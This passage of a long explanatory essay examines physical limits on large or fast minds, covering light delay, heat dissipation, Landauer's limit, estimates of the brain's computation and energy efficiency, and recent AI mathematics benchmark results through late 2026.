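If the signal also has to bring back an answer within the same cycle, the limit falls to ct/4.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a synchronised system with one-nanosecond cycles can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. With cycles of one femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, the largest radius is 0.15 micrometres, which would make the whole system about as wide as a thin axon. Sandberg also calculates that a planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could keep all its parts in step at no more than 25 cycles a second, because light takes 0.04 seconds to cross it.

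Faster minds therefore have to be smaller. Sandberg estimated in 1999 that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so an artificial mind working at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. It would have to fit within 30 kilometres to work a thousand times faster, and within 30 metres, the size of a large building, to work a million times faster.

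### The problem of heat

Heat often restricts size more tightly than light does. Consider a sphere that produces P watts of heat in every cubic metre and loses it only by radiating into space. It produces (4/3)πR³P watts in total. Each square metre of its surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The whole surface, 4πR², therefore radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts. The sphere holds a steady temperature when these totals are equal, which gives Sandberg's formula:

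R = 3σT⁴/P

He allows temperatures up to 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular materials melt. A processor might produce 100 million watts per cubic metre, for which the formula gives a maximum radius of 29 centimetres. A brain produces about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, which gives a maximum radius of 2 kilometres.

Both results overstate how large the machines could be, since no existing processor or brain works at 3,600 kelvin. A sphere at 360 kelvin (87°C) radiates only a ten-thousandth as much from each square metre, because radiation is proportional to the fourth power of temperature. At that temperature, the two radii shrink to 29 micrometres and 20 centimetres.

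Designers can do better by pumping coolant through the machine to large radiators outside it, but the pipes take up room and push the computing parts further apart. Sandberg considers switches made from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. In a system with a radius of one kilometre, running at full speed, the pipes would leave less than 1 per cent of the volume for computing. At 3 per cent of full speed, the switches would give off a thousandth of the heat, and the computing parts could fill 86 per cent of the volume.

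Slowing down also allows more total computing in a machine without cooling pipes. A sphere of these switches that cools only by radiation at 3,600 kelvin could have a radius of about 470 metres at full speed and 470 kilometres at 3 per cent. The slower machine would have a billion times the volume, with each part working about 30 times more slowly, so it would do about 30 million times as much computing. It would also be less unified, because the largest region that could stay in step would be only about 30 times wider, while the whole machine would be a thousand times wider. It would therefore contain about 30,000 times as many separate regions.

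Under the formula, a planet-sized machine can give off only a few watts of heat per cubic metre, even at 3,600 kelvin. That is thousands of times less than a brain produces per cubic metre. Sandberg concludes that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build. He expects that any planet-sized computers would either store information more than they process it or use reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information.

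### A planet made of wiring

A "Jupiter brain" is a computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg sketched three of them in his 1999 paper. The most detailed, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He calculates that the pressure inside a solid diamond sphere would break its chemical bonds at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus could not be much bigger. It would run at 4 kelvin, barely warmer than the space around it, and radiate only 10^10 watts, about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors generate.

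Almost all of Zeus is wiring. Sandberg divides its processors and memory into nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond, which is how long the circuits take to switch. Each node has 100 links to other nodes, and one link in a hundred goes to a remote part of the planet. Since two nodes share each link, there is one long link for every two nodes.

An average long link is 12,000 kilometres long and about a tenth of a micrometre wide, so it takes up 1.2 × 10^-7 cubic metres. There is half a long link per node, which comes to 6 × 10^-8 cubic metres, about 2,200 times the node's own volume of 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres. The links therefore fill more than 99.9 per cent of the planet. The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick on top of the wiring, much as the cortex covers the white matter in a brain. These volumes leave room for only about 5 × 10^28 nodes, so Sandberg's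 total of 5 × 10^37 must be a mistake.

Zeus has the same wiring problem as a growing primate brain, but far more extreme. If the density of nodes stays constant, their number grows with the cube of the radius, while the length of a long link grows in proportion to the radius. The volume of wiring therefore grows with the fourth power of the radius, so doubling the radius requires sixteen times as much wiring. A designer could save space by making long links rarer. If one link in 10,000 were long, the wiring would fill only about 22 times as much space as the nodes, but distant regions could exchange far less information.

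Sandberg's other two designs are more extravagant. Uranos is a swarm of separate structures that orbit a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and signals between its nodes take 11 minutes on average. Chronos is a sphere of quark matter, which is denser than an atomic nucleus, with a radius of about 100 kilometres and a mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms. An object of that mass would normally collapse into a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent the collapse, which makes Chronos by far the least believable of the three designs.

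### One mind or a society of minds?

Zeus looks more like a civilisation than a brain when its signal delays are compared with the speed of its circuits. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel along an average long link in Zeus, and a picosecond circuit can switch 40 billion times in that time. A neuron that took 10 milliseconds per step would need almost 13 years to complete as many steps.

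Sandberg thinks something so spread out could still be one mind. He argues that human brains combine fast parts with a slow whole, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in to regulate them. People feel that they act in the present even though awareness can lag by several hundred milliseconds. Patients still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain. He conjectures that more layers of this kind would allow much larger minds, in which a slow top level would experience the quick work of the lower levels as its own.

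A top level that receives summaries and sends out general instructions may be enough to make a mind feel unified, but the feeling is weak evidence of unity. A government works the same way, and a country is not one mind. The more important questions are how long the parts work alone between messages and whether they have separate aims and memories.

How long a region of a mind seems to wait for signals from other regions depends on how fast it thinks as well as how far apart they are. Light needs 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus from side to side. If each region of the planet thought at human speed, none would notice the delay. The delay would feel like a minute to regions that thought a thousand times faster, and like almost 17 hours to regions a million times faster. Like people who keep in touch by overnight post, the fastest regions would form their own opinions and act on them before a reply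 arrived, so speeding up the planet's thinking could turn it from one mind into a society.

Shared aims and memories could keep a system unified despite delays. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Such a group would avoid many of the conflicts that divide human organisations. He also imagines a billion copies of a program regularly pooling everything they learned in the previous hour. But copies with different experiences may reach different conclusions before they next pool their memories. Fast thinking gives them more time to diverge, since a program running at a million times human speed would do 114 years of thinking in an hour.

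Bostrom's reason for denying that the scientific community is a superintelligence suggests testing whether anyone can hold a real-time conversation with a system as a whole. Zeus might pass, since light crosses it in less time than the usual pause between speakers. Uranos would fail with a human partner because its parts would need many minutes to agree on each reply, though it might still converse with another system that took hours over each sentence.

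## How much computation could matter and energy support?

A mind of any speed or size needs energy, and brains set a high standard for using it efficiently. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that a human brain uses 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. How much more efficient other materials could be depends on how close brains already are to the limits of physics.

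### What do brains still do better?

Wilczek thinks artificial minds have powerful advantages in principle, but in 2019 he also listed what brains did better. A brain uses all three dimensions, while a chip is almost flat. Brains repair themselves, and they come with eyes, ears and muscles that evolution has fitted to the world. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, while each unit on a chip has perhaps a hundred connections. Brains also grow from cells that copy themselves, so their sophisticated parts don't have to be made in a factory.

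Wilczek thought engineers could soon build in three dimensions, work around damage and give machines good senses. But he saw nothing in existing engineering like the brain's dense connections or its growth.

Engineers have made the most progress where he expected it. The memory chips beside an AI processor now come in stacks of eight or more layers. The processors themselves are still mostly flat, partly because heat escapes slowly from the inner layers of a stack. Manufacturers also put spare circuits on large chips and switch off faulty ones, which works around defects but doesn't repair them.

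Dense connections still use a lot of energy. A standard AI processor multiplies every input by every weight, so its energy use rises with the square of the number of artificial neurons, according to Chiel and colleagues. Ten times as many neurons need a hundred times as much energy. Brains avoid this steep rise because each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others and most are silent at any moment. Some chips copy these features, though the leading AI systems still run on conventional processors. Intel's Loihi 2 computes with brief spikes, as neurons do, and SpiNNcloud's machines have many links between neighbouring units but few over long distances.

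Growth is the advantage engineers are furthest from matching. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster describe networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves and use less energy than a modern graphics processor. These networks are hard to control, which limits their uses. They also fall far short of reproducing themselves, since someone still has to supply the wires.

### What does it cost to erase a bit?

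In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the computer no longer holds any record of its old value. But physics does not allow information to vanish, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The information passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum amount, known as the Landauer limit, is

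E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, comes from the two values the bit could have had. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this gives

E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

A supply of 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, is therefore enough for at most

20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second

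In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, accepts a similar figure as a rough first bound on the brain. He adds that a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula describes a simple system at a single temperature, whereas a brain constantly takes in new information and has many correlated signals.

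Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of Sandberg's planet-sized computer, the same energy would erase almost 80 times as many bits. This would not help much on Earth, because refrigeration would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

The limit applies only to steps that erase information, and some steps don't. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be recovered from the output. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost unless the machine keeps the inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be carried out using only steps that can be undone, an approach called reversible computing.

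Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that reversible computing does not avoid the limit, because the machine has to erase everything it stored along the way before it can be used again. Bennett's method avoids most of this erasure. The machine copies its final result and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. Only the input and the copied result still have to be erased. A calculation with a trillion steps and a short answer could therefore need very little energy, though it would take about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory. The steps would also have to be slow, because fast switching wastes energy.

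Reversible computing therefore seems physically possible, but it is a long way from being practical. Wolpert said in 2020 that most physicists in his field regarded it as a non-starter.

### How much does a brain compute?

Researchers usually compare brains with chips using a common unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Brains do not work in FLOPs, so they ask how many a computer would need to do the same tasks.

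The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that scaled up by the number of neurons and reached 10^13.

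In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec checks his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rates Deep Blue at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and thinks it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

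The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He points out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the signals it sends need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

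Carlsmith gives most weight to counting signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Allowing 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron to compute whether it fires gives the same range. Bostrom's 1998 figure of 100 signals a second at each synapse would raise the number of signals at least 100-fold.

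| Method in Carlsmith's report | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up image-recognition programs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Comparing the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
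| Landauer limit at 20 watts, if each FLOP erased one bit | 7 × 10^21 |

The estimate from image recognition shows how uncertain these methods are. One good program needs a billion FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. To scale this up, Carlsmith has to make what he calls "very made-up" guesses about what share of the brain's visual areas does the same job and how much better people are at it.

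In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees an under 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Less than these amounts might also be enough. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough to build one, though fewer might do.

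Neuroscience is too limited to narrow the range much. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide variety of situations.

Chiel and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate, in which mimicking a human brain would take far more energy than the United States produces in a year. That estimate draws on a project that set out to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, so it mainly measures the energy needed to copy tissue on today's computers. A machine that only has to do a brain's tasks could leave out most of that detail.

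Whether brains appear more efficient than chips also depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, a brain does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which would make the brain five times as efficient. The brain would be 500 times as efficient at the top of Carlsmith's main range, but at the bottom chips would already be 20 times as efficient as the brain.

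### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong, that a brain of our size is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit on energy efficiency. If he is right, a computer that matched the brain's efficiency could improve on it at most about tenfold. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the gap at about a factor of a million.

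To allow for noise, Cannell first sets the energy needed for a reliable bit at 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about 50 times the Landauer limit. At room temperature that limit is about 0.02 electronvolts. Heat shakes every component at random, so a bit held in place by so little energy would be wrong almost half the time. The error rate falls to about 1 per cent at 0.1 electronvolts, and errors become extremely rare at 1 electronvolt.

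He then applies that energy per bit to wiring. He treats a wire as a row of "tiles" about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that a signal uses the energy of one bit in each tile. Sending a reliable bit one millimetre then takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which is close to what wires on real chips use. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring carrying ten bits a second, which by this estimate would use about 1 watt.

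Synapses need energy too. Cannell assumes that they multiply signals in analogue form, using the number of charged particles to represent a value. Small numbers of particles are imprecise because of random variation, and he calculates that each multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles and roughly 6,000 electronvolts. The synapses would need 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second. By this accounting, the brain wastes little of the 10 watts he says it uses.

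Cannell also explains why brains are slow. Each part of a brain stores information and computes in the same place, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch its weights from separate memory. By his figures, moving the weights of a brain-sized network three centimetres, a hundred times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. A brain leaves the weights where they are and sends only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer. He calculates that an equivalent machine with the same design would use 10 kilowatts running a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts running a million times faster. Fast minds therefore remain possible, but the power they need rises in proportion to their speed, much as Hanson assumed.

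*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes the noise, synapse and wiring calculations. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A paper by the computer engineer Michael Frank, which Cannell cites, makes the same point. A synapse's work could also be done digitally. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way need use no more than 2 × 8 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

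The reply's objection about wires is that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it could recover the energy that set it moving. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell answered that light's wavelength is too long for the fine wiring on chips and that superconductors are impractical.

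In the discussion below that reply, Cannell said he had always meant the limits of conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed he should say so more carefully. He described reversible computing as essentially the work of Frank and a few students.

The dispute led to a contest, announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The organiser offered to reward serious technical engagement without judging who was right. Over a hundred comments followed. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, four people won $150 each: Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes, and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil and spxtr. Cannell helped pay for the prizes.

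Byrnes argued against the tile model using the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Electrical signals travel so fast that the voltage rises at almost the same time along the whole wire. No tile copies a bit from the one before it, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each nanometre. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he adds that he did not think the disagreement directly mattered to the risks from AI.

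The contest also produced a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable that loses 0.906 watts when it carries a 1-watt signal and can in theory transmit 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as the lowest figure for his wires. Cannell replied that his model gives the right answer for thick cables if the tile length is set to the distance an electron travels between collisions.

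That reply makes the model harder to test, because the size of a tile now depends on the wire. Critics also had a simpler explanation for why Cannell's figure matches real chips. The energy needed to charge a wire is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. For typical chip wires at 1 volt, this comes to about 70 femtojoules per millimetre. At a tenth of the voltage, the energy would be a hundred times lower, so the match reflects engineers' choice of voltage and is weak evidence about thermodynamics.

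The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's views, ended up much more sceptical of them. He thought the tile model "likely invalid", but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The contest therefore weakened Cannell's case, but the prizes did not establish who was right about the physics.

The most basic disagreement between the two sides is whether a computer must throw away the energy it uses to hold and send each bit. Today's chips and brains both do, so Cannell's argument is relevant to the next generation or two of hardware. Physics does not seem to require it, though, and the critics' question of what physics requires is more relevant to a claim about the most powerful minds that could ever exist.

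The physicist Jess Riedel also considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the thermodynamic limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the cell's protein-making machinery comes within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's bound, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that an ideal chip erases ten bits per FLOP, as Forethought assumes. The chip would then need 10^16 erasures per second, while 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10^21, almost 700,000 times as many. That is close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the factor would still be almost 7,000.

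### What is the most that a kilogram of matter could compute?

Lloyd's paper asks what physics would allow if engineering were no obstacle. To compute, a system has to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics limits how fast that can happen. A system with average energy E needs at least

Δt = πħ / 2E

seconds for each change, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. It can therefore make at most 2E/πħ changes a second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the maximum is

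2 × 9 × 10^16 / (π × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second

Dividing the work among more processors does not change this total. If N logic gates share the energy, each gets 1/N of it and runs N times slower. Lloyd notes that parallel hardware can still suit some problems better.

The Landauer limit concerns how much energy a machine turns into heat each second, while Lloyd's bound concerns how much energy the machine contains. A machine could in principle reuse the same energy, as a pendulum does, so it would not need a power supply to compute at Lloyd's bound.

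The figure does not show that a machine reaching the bound can be built. Almost all the energy in a laptop is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. To reach the bound, a machine would have to compute with all of that energy, and 9 × 10^16 joules is as much as a 21-megaton nuclear bomb releases. The machine would also need complete control of every particle and isolation from its surroundings. Real computers use billions of electrons to store one bit, for reliability and ease of manufacture. Lloyd points out that small quantum computers have reached the speed limit for single operations, but he doesn't guarantee that any computer will reach the overall bound.

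Ordinary solid matter gives a more useful upper limit. Lloyd's formula allows 10^15 changes a second with 1 electronvolt, about the energy of a weak chemical bond. This is the same as Sandberg's limit for molecular switches. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. If every atom switched at that rate, the total would be 5 × 10^40 operations a second, ten orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure.

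A machine that erased a bit with every operation could not reach even that. This kilogram would then give off at least 10^20 watts of heat, hundreds of times more than all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. It could run at full speed only if nearly all its operations were reversible.

### How much room for improvement is left?

Forethought estimates how far AI could advance before it meets effective physical limits. It measures this in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling either the hardware or its software efficiency doubles effective compute. The estimates come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and they leave out human constraints such as regulation.

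| Source of improvement | Room in orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | Programs can learn far more efficiently than people |
| Chips of the current kind | 2 | Epoch's estimate of a 200-fold gain |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | 6 in total | Each FLOP erases about ten bits |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI gets a much larger share of a solar-powered economy |
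| The rest of the Sun's output | 9 more | Collectors in space capture all of it |

The software figure is the weakest. Forethought starts from 10^24 FLOP for everything a person learns in a lifetime. A brain that did 10^15 FLOP per second would reach that total in about 32 years, so Carlsmith's main range alone would move the starting point by two orders of magnitude either way. Forethought also assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP and that each FLOP would be about as useful as one in a brain. People would therefore learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6, which gives five orders of magnitude.

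Forethought projected the figure for GPT-6 before OpenAI had released a model of that name, assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The comparison also assumes that a person starts learning from nothing, although evolution has already shaped the brain. If human learning depends heavily on that inherited structure, a program without it might never learn as efficiently.

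Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little time in focused study, better teaching material is possible, and evolution searched blindly for brain designs. These are sensible reasons to expect some improvement, but the top of the range is a million times the bottom. No known law sets a limit for learning programs as Landauer's does for erasing bits.

The estimates for chips have a firmer basis. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Forethought estimates that each FLOP takes about ten erasures, because it turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, which is lower by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

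That figure assumes nearly perfect circuits. Carlsmith calculates that with current designs for multiplying numbers, 20 watts would support only about 10^19 FLOP per second at the Landauer limit, which implies about 700 bit erasures per FLOP. That would leave room for improvement of between four and five orders of magnitude, though reversible computing could increase it again.

Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects a 200-fold gain from conventional chips. This is fairly close to Cannell's view that graphics processors in 2021 were roughly 10 to 100 times short of their practical limits. People who disagree about the physics of wires can therefore still expect similar progress from conventional chips.

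Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Raising that share to between 10 and 30 per cent would increase their supply 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of about five orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is very generous. The world generates an average of about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity, and 3,000 times that is about 10^16 watts. Sunlight delivers roughly 9 × 10^16 watts to the Earth's surface. To supply that much electricity, solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would have to cover more than half of the planet's surface, land and ocean combined. Covering 1 per cent would give only about 50 times today's supply.

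The arithmetic behind the last nine orders of magnitude is sound, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. The engineering is entirely speculative, and signal delays would divide machines spread around a star into many separate minds.

Adding the central figures gives a total gain of 23 orders of magnitude with energy from the Earth and 32 with all the Sun's output. With the low figure for software and only Epoch's gain in chips, the total on Earth falls to 16. These totals assume that improvements in software, chips and energy multiply without limiting one another, and that nothing else, such as memory or raw materials, runs short first.

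A machine can exceed a brain's computing rate without most of this room for improvement, because it can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, 100 megawatts of today's chips could do 10^21 FLOP per second. That is a million times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and 10,000 times the top of his main range, though moving data between chips would reduce the useful amount. Even if Cannell's limits on efficiency are correct, they would make such a machine expensive to run but would not prevent anyone from building it.

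## How far would more computation raise ability?

Extra computation makes a mind more able only if someone finds a way to use it for better thinking. A machine that does a million times as many operations as a brain could use them all to count upwards and achieve nothing.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms he describes that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

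Extra computation raises speed fairly directly, except where work has to wait for something else. It also adds members to a collective, which helps most when a job divides into parts. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Quality is harder to raise, because it isn't obvious what ten times as much of it would mean. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species. He suggests that more parallel hardware could work like a larger working memory and let a mind consider more things at once.

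Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a large enough team of ordinary minds might design a better one. That depends on how much research speeds up when more researchers join. One commenter on the guide used four published lists to count significant advances in science and technology. He found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. He blames poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read most of what their colleagues publish. A physicist who works on graphene replied that the easy experiments in his field had run out.

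These explanations have different consequences for AI. Copies of an artificial mind that pooled their memories might overcome the shortage of readers, but this would not create more easy discoveries. The count is weak evidence, because people who compile such lists may pick a similar number of highlights from every period, however much was discovered.

### What does ten times more training buy?

For language models, researchers can measure part of the step from computation to quality. A model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training uses more computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a law that, for the best balance of model size and training text,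 takes the form

L = E + k / C^a

Here C is the computation used in training and k is a constant. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their results give E ≈ 1.69 and a ≈ 0.15.

The largest model they trained this way, Chinchilla, had a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum of 1.69. Ten times as much computation divides that excess by 10^0.15, or about 1.41, and leaves 0.18. The loss therefore falls to 1.87, a drop of less than 4 per cent. The typical probability the model gives the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.4 per cent.

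An improvement this small can still matter a great deal. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 37 per cent of such proofs, and one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 90 per cent. A test that gives marks only for finished proofs would seem to show a sudden new ability, although accuracy on each step had improved gradually.

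A fall in loss might come from a new ability or only from better guesses about surnames and punctuation. Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing particular abilities.

### What did tests in 2025 and 2026 find?

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

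These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the corrections raised all scores, so they account for part of the rise. But on the original problems, GPT-5 Pro had already scored 13 per cent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38 per cent.

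OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives no sign that this access gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems Epoch had withheld and 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see.

None of this isolates the effect of computation, because developers also changed their data and training methods. Running one model many times gives a cleaner comparison. In October 2025 a researcher at Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted every problem it solved at least once. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new solutions, and that the total seemed to level off below 50 per cent. Adding every run of every other model Epoch had tested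 brought the total to 57 per cent. Less than a year later, a single new model solved nearly all of the hardest tier, though on corrected problems. More attempts by the earlier models could not have achieved that, so the gain was in quality.

FrontierMath's problems have known answers. Open problems are a harder test, and the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Early claims that AI had solved some were unreliable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten, but the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

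In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a new proof for an Erdős problem, more or less on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into it, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports. Many Erdős problems are still open only because nobody has seriously tried them, and people rarely report a model's failures. Tao estimated that AI tools at the time could solve 1 to 2 per cent of the open problems with minimal human help.

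*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

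Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Total spending rose about elevenfold, from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, while the number of problems solved rose from two to five. These results may understate Astra's ability, because the Lean requirement can make a proof much longer. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

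Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation each one took.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year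 wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

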